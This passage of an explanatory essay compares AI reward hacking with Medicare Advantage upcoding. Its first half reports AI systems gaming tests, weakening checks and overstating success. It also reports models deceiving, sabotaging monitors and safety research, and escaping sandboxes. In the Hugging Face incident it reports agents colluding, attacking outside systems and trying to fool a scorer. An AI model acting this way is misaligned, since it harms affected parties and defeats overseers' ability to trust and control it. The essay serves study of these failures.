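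To check the method, the researchers tested it on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had deliberately trained to reward hack. One, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other was based on Kimi K2.5, and its gap changed far less, which matched Redwood's own view that it had acquired a weaker tendency to hack.

These results show what reinforcement learning can do to a model when nobody counteracts it. They are weaker evidence about the released o3, which went through safety training. But the 33 points for an unmodified model suggest that some reward-seeking is present without special effort to produce it.

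### Does the model want reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the common assumption that a sufficiently clever system trained on reward will come to want reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would skip the pizza if it still got the reward.

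Turner argues that the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computation came just before it, which "chisels" patterns of thought into the network. The agent itself doesn't receive the reward. When an agent learns to get pizza, the computations that lead to reward are presumably about finding and eating pizza, so the trained agent may care about pizza, or about something that usually went along with it. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin or the reward.

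One objection concerns the argument's scope. In a note added in 2023, Turner restricted it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns, without planning with a model of the world. Critics point to systems such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching ahead for moves it predicts will win, and so aims at predicted reward in a fairly literal sense. Some critics say the same of large language models, but the choice of algorithm alone can't establish this, because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods.

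Another reply is that the title conflates the training algorithm with the policy it produces. A reinforcement learning algorithm is designed to push towards higher reward, but one has to examine the policy to find out whether it also pursues reward.

Turner doesn't think the recent wave of reward hacking refutes the essay. A model that hard-codes answers has found an unintended solution, which is different from valuing reward for its own sake. The worked example supports this, because its model games the tests 99.6 percent of the time without any concept of reward.

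The o3 experiments are harder to dismiss. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4, which is quite close to pursuing the reward instead of the task. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Even so, Turner seems right that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seekers, while the o3 results are good evidence that it sometimes does.

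### From gaming tests to other misconduct

Because one set of parameters controls everything a model does, learning to game tests might also change how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already studied in a controlled setting how specification gaming could in principle lead to worse behaviour. Its November 2025 paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, examined the question in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its real models. In Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research.

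Anthropic then trained the model further on human feedback. This removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by talking to it could have concluded the problem was gone. Changing the instructions used in training worked better.

In 2026 Anthropic researchers ran a larger experiment to see what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. It would also give advice on making bioweapons when it predicted that this would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack.

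But the misconduct was closely tied to grading. When a test had no clear grader, or no misbehaviour that would score well, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, whereas the 2025 study did find sabotage of safety research. In both experiments, gaming the tests led to much worse behaviour, but the results differ on how far the damage spreads. A model that has learned to satisfy the grader is dangerous mainly when doing so requires harm, while one that has learned to be deceptive in general could be dangerous anywhere.

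### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

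To pass, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness did not allow the exploit. Within hours the agents had an illegitimate way to get the right flags, but they hesitated to use it. They had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would check how they got the flags and fail them for cheating.

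The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' chains of thought. Some agents wanted solutions to specific tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. METR likewise judges that stealing legitimate solutions was a weaker motive, since many agents were already confident that their task had none.

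As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Their behaviour followed from a false belief about the grader. This fits reward-seeking much better than simple habit, because training cannot have rewarded them for evading a check that did not exist in the test.

Habit may still have played a part. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months while OpenAI, without knowing this, kept training them. Training would then have made successful exploits more likely, as in the worked example. METR could not test this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

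Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the others could learn something about the scorer. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for volunteers that were nearly out of budget, and they told agents that had already seen an illegitimate flag that they had no score left to lose. But METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers". Of 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined it, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

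The agents tried extensively to mislead the automated scorer but, Greenblatt says, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That conclusion depends on the agents' chains of thought, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning often doesn't match its final action. The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and that model was itself responsible for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The conclusion about the agents' main motive is still fairly secure, because so much of what they did makes sense only as an attempt to understand or fool the scorer.

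### How often current models game their tests

Published rates of reward hacking for 2026 models range from 0 to about 80 percent, largely because the tests differ so much. Rogero collects several of them. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest, gives figures from Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident. The newest figures are in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by peralice (2026), who ran a set of honeypots, tasks that give the model a tempting opportunity to cheat.

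| What the test counted | Model | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reward hack on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 80% | Rogero |
| Successful software fixes that copied a known solution | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 63% | Rogero |
| Hacks on impossible coding problems, under two conditions | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% and 20% | *Reward Hacking* |
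| Going beyond the authorized target on a difficult or impossible task | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48% | OpenAI |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | OpenAI |
| Cheating in honeypots | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 30% | peralice |
| The same | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 10% | peralice |

None of the rates in the table comes from ordinary use. The first two come from benchmarks that measure ability, while the honeypots, the impossible coding problems and OpenAI's test are designed to tempt a model to cheat. In real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found that models frequently overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, Transluce classed nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe.

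It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, although GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third comparison found the opposite. However, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance. Its pre-release checks also gave no warning of the misalignment behind cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

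Recent models have the lowest rates in the table, which may partly reflect progress. But a few days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, though this is an impression rather than a measured rate.

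Another problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts from its behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model's awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice in 43 percent of these transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

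In one honeypot that peralice tested, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice's impression is that outside recognisable honeypots it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

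## What does AI do in Medicare coding, and who is doing the optimizing?

The models in those tests cheated on their assigned tasks. AI tools in Medicare Advantage are used more narrowly, to point out diagnoses that may be missing from an enrollee's file. People at the insurer, or at a company it hires, choose what the tools look for and what to do with the results.

### What the tools do

Some software can search a patient's chart for passages that suggest a diagnosis missing from that year's claims, and propose a code for it. For example, the notes might mention home oxygen although no claim lists chronic respiratory failure. One way to build such software is to train a model on charts that professional coders have already coded, so that it predicts which codes an experienced coder would assign.

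Optum, a part of UnitedHealth Group that also sells services to other insurers, advertises this kind of software by the money it brings in. Optum's *Chart Recoding and Reprocessing Yields Substantial Gain* describes a regional health plan whose risk scores seemed too low. Optum's AI reviewed about 1,000 charts from 147 enrollees and found additional diagnoses worth about $357,000 a year, or roughly $2,400 per enrollee. Companies advertise their successes, so the average review probably finds less.

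Collecting and reading charts is expensive, so insurers also use models that rank charts before anyone opens them. Optum says its AI prioritizes the charts most likely to support unreported diagnosis codes. A model like this could learn from past reviews which clues tend to precede a successful search, such as an insulin prescription in a file with no diabetes code. It predicts whether a search will add a code, not whether the patient is ill. According to Optum's *AI-enabled retrospective risk adjustment program*, the company's targeting leaves out "zero-value charts". These presumably have no codes to add, but they may still show that a code already sent to CMS is wrong.

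While a patient is in the room, the electronic record may prompt the doctor with a diagnosis that would fit the patient's prescriptions or test results. HCC Buddy's *OIG's first MA compliance guidance since 1999 names AI EHR prompts* (2026), written for professional coders, advises them to treat such a prompt as a lead. They can code the diagnosis only if the doctor's own notes from that visit address it.

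The doctor therefore formally makes the final decision, but a busy doctor may accept whatever diagnosis is already on the screen. For example, Senate investigators found that software at UnitedHealth automatically filled in a diagnosis of alcohol dependence. If the doctor didn't replace it with a better one, it could stay in the patient's file permanently.

AI doesn't inherently raise risk scores. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which draft visit notes from a recording. HCC Buddy cites a study of simulated visits in which about 76 percent of the scribes' errors were omissions. Leaving out a condition that the doctor discussed can lower the patient's risk score but can't raise it.

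In February 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, began investigating UnitedHealth and asked whether a trained reviewer confirms every diagnosis that the company's AI identifies. Having a human reviewer doesn't settle who controls the outcome, because managers still choose which charts the reviewer sees, how much evidence is enough, and whether the reviewer looks for codes to remove as well as codes to add.

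### How an accurate model can inflate payment

According to HHS OIG, insurers can use chart reviews both to add diagnoses that nobody had submitted and to delete those submitted in error. An insurer that only adds diagnoses can be overpaid even if its software never makes a mistake.

Suppose 300 of an insurer's 1,000 enrollees have a certain illness. Doctors report it for 240 of them, miss the other 60, and also report it for 40 enrollees who don't have it. The insurer then runs a perfect model over all the charts, and it identifies the 60 missing cases and the 40 false ones. The table uses the payment of $3,140 per diagnosis from the earlier example.

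| What the insurer does | Diagnoses reported | Payment error |
|---|---|---|
| No chart review | 280 | $62,800 too little |
| Adds the missing cases and deletes the false ones | 300 | none |
| Only adds, with a model that finds half the missing cases | 310 | $31,400 too much |
| Only adds, with the perfect model | 340 | $125,600 too much |

In general,

payment error = (false diagnoses left in − true cases still missing) × payment per diagnosis

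Before the review, the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out. An insurer that only adds removes the mistakes that cost it money and keeps the ones that pay, so a better model makes the overpayment larger. All 60 new diagnoses are true, and an auditor who checked only those would find nothing wrong. (The example treats payment as correct when the reported diagnoses match the real ones, so it leaves aside the overpayment that comes from under-recording in traditional Medicare.)

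In practice, chart reviews add conditions far more often than they remove them. KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* (2025) analysed data from 2022, when Medicare Advantage had about 29 million enrollees. For 17 percent of them, a chart review added a condition that raised the payment and appeared on no record from a doctor or hospital. A review removed one for just over 1 percent.

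That ratio isn't proof of gaming, because an honest review will mostly add codes if doctors forget to record real illnesses much more often than they record false ones. But the inspector general's audits found many unsupported codes among high-risk diagnoses, so there are certainly codes to delete. The differences between insurers are also hard to explain by forgetfulness alone. At UnitedHealth, reviews added a paying condition for 23 percent of enrollees and removed one for fewer than 1 percent. At Kaiser Permanente, the figures were 4 percent and just under 4 percent.

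Kaiser shows that a large insurer can delete diagnosis codes about as often as it adds them. Its coding may still have other problems, since it recently agreed to a $556 million settlement over Medicare Advantage. KFF left out cases in which an insurer replaced a whole visit record, so the actual number of deletions may be somewhat higher.

### The Senate report on UnitedHealth

On January 12, 2026, the Judiciary Committee's majority staff published *How UnitedHealth Group Puts the Risk in Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment*, based on more than 50,000 pages of documents from the company, including training materials, internal policies and software documentation. According to *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth’s Record*, a summary from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, the staff concluded that UnitedHealth captures more diagnoses than any other Medicare Advantage insurer and appears to be gaming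 the system.

People do most of the work that the staff describe. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth sends nurses to enrollees' homes, employs coders to review charts again, and pays outside doctors to check patients for certain diseases. Many doctors also record diagnoses through workflows that the company controls. AI helps direct this work. *UnitedHealth Used Aggressive Diagnosing Strategy to Boost Federal Funding for Medicare Advantage* (Xu, 2026) reports that the company uses AI to scan billions of records for patients who may have "untapped" illnesses.

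Much of the Senate report is about definitions, which have little to do with software. In its guidance, UnitedHealth tells doctors to diagnose physical dependence in patients who take opioids as prescribed and would have withdrawal symptoms if they stopped abruptly, even if they have never had such symptoms. The diagnosis can lead to a code that also covers moderate and severe opioid use disorder.

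The Alzheimer's Association recommends a full evaluation for dementia after a positive screening test. UnitedHealth taught its providers that two of four signs are generally enough for a diagnosis: an abnormal cognitive test, disorientation, memory problems and a loss of independence in daily life. Nurses on home visits also looked for fingers bent like a swan's neck, a possible sign of rheumatoid arthritis that can also result from an injury.

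A model trained on the decisions of coders who follow this guidance would learn the same definitions. If it agreed with the coders 99 percent of the time, its developers could fairly call it accurate, but that figure would measure how well the model had learned the company's guidance, not how many of the patients had dementia.

UnitedHealth disputes the staff's characterization, saying that its programmes comply with CMS requirements and that government audits have confirmed this (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The same article notes that the staff cited no new evidence that UnitedHealth lied about enrollees' health or broke the rules on risk scores. Murphy points out in *Grassley Report of UnitedHealth Group takes aim at these 20 diagnoses* that the staff also conceded that coding can vary without upcoding, because doctors differ in how they interpret cases and medical societies in how they define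 illnesses. By the terms used here, the Senate staff are therefore accusing UnitedHealth of specification gaming, not fraud.

The average risk scores that the staff cite are also inconclusive. In 2021 they were 1.35 at UnitedHealth, 1.26 in Medicare Advantage as a whole and 1.07 in traditional Medicare, but sicker enrollees could explain part of the difference.

UnitedHealth has some evidence that its diagnoses are supported. Payer Perspectives' *UHC’s HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question* describes FTI Consulting's review of 200 randomly chosen home visits from 2025, which found support in the medical record for 96.6 percent of condition categories. This is strong evidence against a charge of inventing diagnoses but a weaker answer to the Senate staff, because a nurse who applies a loose definition of dementia will usually write a note that supports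 the diagnosis. Researchers also complained that the review left out what happened after the visits, so it doesn't show whether anyone treated the conditions the nurses found.

### What the inspector general objects to

Three weeks after the Senate report, the HHS Office of Inspector General published *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance*, its first compliance guidance for the programme since 1999. The guidance is voluntary, but it lists practices that the office considers potentially fraudulent or abusive. Frier Levitt, a law firm that advises medical companies, quotes the passage on AI. The passage covers queries to doctors, "including prompts generated by artificial intelligence algorithms", that lead them to add diagnoses a patient didn't have or that made no difference to the patient's care.

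The last part of that passage matters most for the comparison with AI because it covers true diagnoses that play no part in a patient's care, like the 80-year-old's untreated vascular disease. The office also lists failing to delete a code after a chart review shows it is unsupported. Norwood's *You need to have it both ways* uses the term one-way audit for a review that only adds codes, and tells coders that the Justice Department disapproves of the practice.

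The guidance applies to people's questions as well as to automated prompts, so its objections are not to AI as such. It also suggests that insurers use AI to find doctors whose coding is unusual. Much the same software could then find both missing codes and suspicious ones. Frier Levitt adds that a company that continues a listed practice will find it harder to say later that it didn't know better. That warning is for the people who run the software, since they are the ones who can know better and pay any penalty.

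### Three ways to put a model to work

Whether any of this is reward hacking depends on what the developers trained the model to do. An insurer that wants more revenue could use a model that imitates human coders, an agent instructed to raise revenue, or a model trained to raise revenue.

A model trained by imitation learns to copy expert coders. Its training score improves when it matches the expert, and a code worth $5,000 counts the same as one worth nothing. The firm brings in the revenue motive at every other stage, when it writes the experts' guidelines, chooses the charts and decides which of the model's suggestions to submit. If the firm games Medicare this way, it is using the model as a tool, much as it would use a spreadsheet.

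An instructed agent is a language model with access to patients' records and an order such as "find $2 million in unreported diagnoses by Friday". It can plan and may find a method its manager hadn't thought of. But the money appears only in its instructions, and finding a valuable code doesn't change its parameters. If it submits doubtful codes because the manager wants revenue, it is gaming Medicare's formula on the manager's behalf. If it invents a doctor's visit to meet the target, it is cheating the manager too, perhaps because of a habit it learned when earlier training rewarded it for gaming tests.

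A revenue-trained model gets its reward from the money itself, or from having its codes accepted. Suppose a patient has a mild form of an illness. The code for the mild form pays $3,140 and gets past the checks 90 percent of the time, while the code for the severe form pays $9,000 and gets past them half the time. The expected rewards are

mild: 0.9 × $3,140 = $2,826
severe: 0.5 × $9,000 = $4,500

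Reinforcement learning would make the severe code more likely, even though the patient doesn't have the severe illness and the checks stop half of these codes. A large enough penalty for each rejected code would make the severe code less likely instead.

Only the revenue-trained model can be a reward hacker in the strict sense, and whether it is one depends on what its developers wanted. If they wanted accurate coding but rewarded accepted codes because those were easy to count, a model that exaggerates has hacked its reward. The same model would be doing what its developers intended if they wanted revenue, so an engineer checking it for misalignment would find none, even though Medicare would lose the same amount.

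Published evidence doesn't show that anyone in this industry has trained a model on revenue. Optum advertises its results in dollars, and Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used ‘Aggressive’ Medicare Strategy* (2026) describes a workforce "augmented by artificial intelligence", but neither shows that money served as a training signal. Software that finds valuable codes may have learned from coders who look for them. Companies rarely publish how they train such systems, so a revenue-trained model could exist without outsiders knowing. For now, anyone who calls Medicare Advantage coding an example of AI reward hacking is assuming that a model was trained on revenue, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

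A milder version is easier to imagine, in which an insurer tries three chart-reading programs and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue. The insurer has then selected for revenue, even though none of the programs was trained on it. Repeated for years, this could produce software that codes aggressively even if no engineer set out to build it.

### Experiments on delegating and competing

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues gave participants tasks, such as reporting a die roll, in which they could earn more by cheating, and let them delegate the reporting to a machine. Participants asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a broad goal or choose the examples it learned from than when they had to tell it precisely what to do.

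The experiments also compared language models with human agents who received instructions in ordinary language. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Task-specific warnings reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

These results are most relevant to the instructed agent. A manager who wouldn't write "report dementia in people who don't have it" might be comfortable asking for "complete capture of risk". A human coder who received that order might refuse or go to the authorities. Benjamin Poehling, a former finance director at UnitedHealth, did something similar in 2011 when he sued the company, alleging that it searched charts for codes to add while ignoring inaccurate ones. An insurer that replaces its coders with agents loses some of the people who could object. Still, the participants were individuals playing for small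 sums, without a compliance department or the risk of a federal lawsuit, so we can't infer from the results how an insurer would behave.

The closest thing to a model trained on revenue is in *Moloch's Bargain*, where El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news articles. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by another language model, picked the one they preferred. The simplest training method discarded the losing pitch and trained the model to write more like the winner. A second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

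El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. They then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content. The table gives results for the method that used comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | Harm counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
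| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the trained model won more often and was less truthful. El and Zou also saw the gain in sales with human participants, who compared pairs of product descriptions from the Llama model before and after training and preferred the later version in 520 of 925 cases.

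However, the effect is easy to overstate. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, but the checker still found none in more than 95 percent of them. In sales, Qwen misrepresented more products but won hardly any more customers. Llama's posts became both more popular and more truthful. The paper's abstract also reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3 percent gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent.

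So training for approval often makes a model less honest, but how much less depends on the model and on what the audience likes. The simulated customers never checked the pitches against the facts or sued anyone. An insurer submits its codes to a payer that checks some of them. Those checks might discourage a revenue-trained model from exaggerating, or might teach it which exaggerations get through. The second possibility is serious because a language model rediscovered most of the loopholes in Liu and colleagues' simulated rule systems. Both studies are good evidence about what could happen if an insurer trained a model on revenue.

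### Does the market do the training?

The best argument for the analogy treats the whole market as the thing that learns, so it holds even if no model is trained on revenue. An insurer can spend some of the money from extra diagnoses on lower premiums or better dental cover, which attract enrollees from insurers that code less. Even if no manager intended to game anything, insurers that happened to code more would grow, and the others would shrink or copy them. After some years heavy coding would be common, just as rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent in training.

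The arithmetic is even the same. Suppose insurers that code hard start with 10 percent of enrollees and grow 5 percent a year faster than the rest. After n years,

odds that an enrollee is with a hard coder = (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 1.05ⁿ

This has the same form as the rule for the coding model that learned to game its tests, but that model needed only ten updates, while the insurers in this example would need about 45 years to go from 10 percent to half of the market. With that growth advantage, selection alone would be too slow to explain much of what has happened in Medicare Advantage.

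Profitable coding practices spread much faster when insurers copy them. Fierce Healthcare's *Senate report dings UnitedHealth's MA risk adjustment policies* quotes the Senate staff's finding that other insurers pay UnitedHealth for its insights into coding opportunities. When CMS stopped paying for a large group of codes, UnitedHealth was able to look for new opportunities, and the staff warn that other insurers could follow its lead. An insurer can thus adopt a profitable practice within a year by buying it, without any insurer first going out of business.

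UnitedHealth is the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, with 29 percent of enrollees in 2023, and by the staff's account the most successful at coding. This seems to support the argument, but UnitedHealth may code hard because it is big, since Grassley's office itself says that insurers with more resources can capture more diagnoses. Humana, the second-largest insurer, added paying conditions through chart reviews for only 9 percent of its enrollees, although it may find them in other ways. In MedPAC's comparison of the ten largest insurers, some still coded less than traditional Medicare in 2024. They probably would not have lasted so long if light coding were a severe competitive disadvantage.

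Competition rewards insurers that code more intensively, but it also rewards many other things, including a good network of doctors and a well-known name. It is probably best seen as one pressure on managers, who can also read the payment formula themselves.

### Taking away the AI, or the money

Removing AI from Medicare Advantage would reduce the extra coding but not end it. Poehling's lawsuit predates today's tools by more than a decade, and so does some of the coding gap that Geruso and Layton measured. In a complaint against DxID, a company that reviewed charts for insurers, the Justice Department alleges that DxID captured thousands of codes it knew didn't meet the required standard. DxID often reviewed records that the doctor, the billing staff and the insurer's own coders had already checked. The department blames DxID's coding policies, which people could follow without AI.

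AI changes which chart reviews are profitable. Suppose it costs $30 for a person to review a chart, and a new diagnosis pays $3,140. The review breaks even if it finds a new diagnosis in one chart out of 105. If software can do the same review for $1, it breaks even at one chart in 3,140. Insurers can then profitably review charts that weren't worth paying a coder to read, and models that rank the charts reduce the cost of the search further. Without AI, insurers would go back to the most promising charts, and some of the $22 billion would disappear. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

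Removing the payment for a diagnosis should have a much larger effect, and Medicare has tried this with individual diagnoses. CMS took dementia out of the payment formula in 2014, partly because of worries about upcoding, and put it back in 2020. Grassley's office cites researchers who found that new dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage then rose by 11.5 percent relative to traditional Medicare. Some of these patients surely had dementia that doctors would otherwise have missed, but there is no obvious reason for dementia itself to have become more common in Medicare Advantage just as Medicare resumed paying for the diagnosis.

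Something similar happened with QuantaFlo, a device UnitedHealth's nurses used on home visits to test for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often causes no symptoms. A Senate committee staff member said UnitedHealth stopped using the device after Medicare's rules changed, Becker's reported in *Senate finds UnitedHealth used ‘aggressive strategies’ in Medicare Advantage*. The rule changes did not affect how well the device worked.

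UnitedHealth wants fewer codes when it is the one paying for them. ThinkAdvisor notes that the company's insurance business is suing Team Health, which provides emergency doctors, over coding that allegedly makes patients look sicker than they are.

If the payments for diagnoses stopped, a model trained by imitation would not change. It would find the same diagnoses in the same charts, and the insurer would either use them to improve care or cancel the software licence. By contrast, a model that had learned to game its own reward would still game tests after its developers removed the reward, because the behaviour would be stored in its parameters.

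## Do the two cases share a mechanism or only a description?

A model can keep gaming after it stops being rewarded for it, which suggests that the two cases have different mechanisms. But many people think one mechanism produces both, and their argument usually starts from Goodhart's law.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a pattern seen in past data usually breaks down when policymakers start using it to control something. This claim is narrower than the popular version of Goodhart's law. The link between diagnoses and spending in traditional Medicare is such a pattern, and so is the link between passing tests and writing good code.

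### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's observation doesn't explain why the pattern breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, anyone who picks the highest scores also picks lucky errors. When both are normally distributed and measured from their averages,

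expected quality = score × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)

An engineer who samples 100 answers and keeps the one that a noisy grader scores highest should expect that answer to be worse than its score suggests. If the grader's errors vary as much as the answers' true quality, an answer that scores 3 points above average is, in expectation, only 1.5 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. CMS's regression already does something similar. If a tenth of the recorded cases of an illness in traditional Medicare are mistakes, the regression averages their costs in with those of the real cases, which lowers the illness's payment weight. But the discount is right only as long as the share of mistakes stays the same.

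Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. In Medicare, CMS estimates the weight for vascular disease from people whose doctors recorded it on ordinary claims. An insurer that searches old charts adds people who have the disease but get no treatment for it, and the weight predicts their costs poorly. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins may be an AI example. A scoring model that slightly overrates these mentions probably does little harm until training produces far more of them than its developers had seen.

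Causal Goodhart happens when the person who relies on a measure breaks its link with the goal. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills may build so many in one place that the windmills slow the wind. In the simplest version, the person changes the measure directly, as when a teacher who wants students to learn raises their grades.

In adversarial Goodhart, somebody else breaks the link, because they have different goals. The best-known case is the cobra effect, named after a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant write the effect of such an incentive as

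agent's new goal = agent's original goal + regulator's measure

This describes an insurer well. Its owners already wanted profit before Medicare started paying for diagnoses, and the payment formula made recording diagnoses one way to get it.

A trained model is harder to place. When a coding model learns to return five stored answers, the engineer may be the only party with a goal, and the engineer's training algorithm has raised the score without improving the code. This case is closer to the teacher who raises grades than to the cobra breeder. A model that reasons about its grader and plans around it is more like the cobra breeder, except that the incentive may have created the model's goal instead of adding to one it already had.

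The four categories also overlap. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that its definition refers to agents while the regressional and extremal definitions are statistical. The author has since mostly dropped the complaint about agents, but the difference in definitions helps explain why one case can fit several labels. For example, insurers that report untreated vascular disease fit both "adversarial" and "extremal" because they are adversaries who push a measure into an unfamiliar range. The labels are useful for describing what went wrong, but two cases with the same label can have different causes.

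### From rat tails to test scores

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by offering a reward for every rat's tail. Soon people noticed living rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats to collect the reward. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that one mechanism, which it calls proxy failure, explains this along with gaming in schools, companies, brains, evolution and AI.

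In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. This creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal if the feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that there are ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. The pressure can be resisted, so failure doesn't always follow.

A proxy can be gamed without anyone intending it. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to reach one. In one observation of opossums, 18 newborns reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. Speed is a proxy for health, but strong forearms also make a newborn fast, so a weak newborn whose growth goes into its forearms can beat a healthier sibling.

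Both of the cases compared here fit the scheme:

| Role | Medicare Advantage | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CMS | The engineer and the training algorithm |
| Goal | Payments that match the cost of care | Code that works |
| Proxy | Risk score | Test score |
| Agents | Insurers | Possible strategies |

The agents, however, are very different in the two cases. For AI, John and colleagues list "potential strategies" as the agents, so the competitors there are ways of acting within one model, like honest work and gaming in the worked example. In Medicare Advantage, the agent is an insurer, a whole organization that can compare strategies before it tries any of them.

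John and colleagues concede that existing formal models tend to apply to a single field, and that they don't know what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like. Nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure. They offer a set of conditions under which to expect proxy failure, which is more useful than a shared description but doesn't explain how the failure happens in each case.

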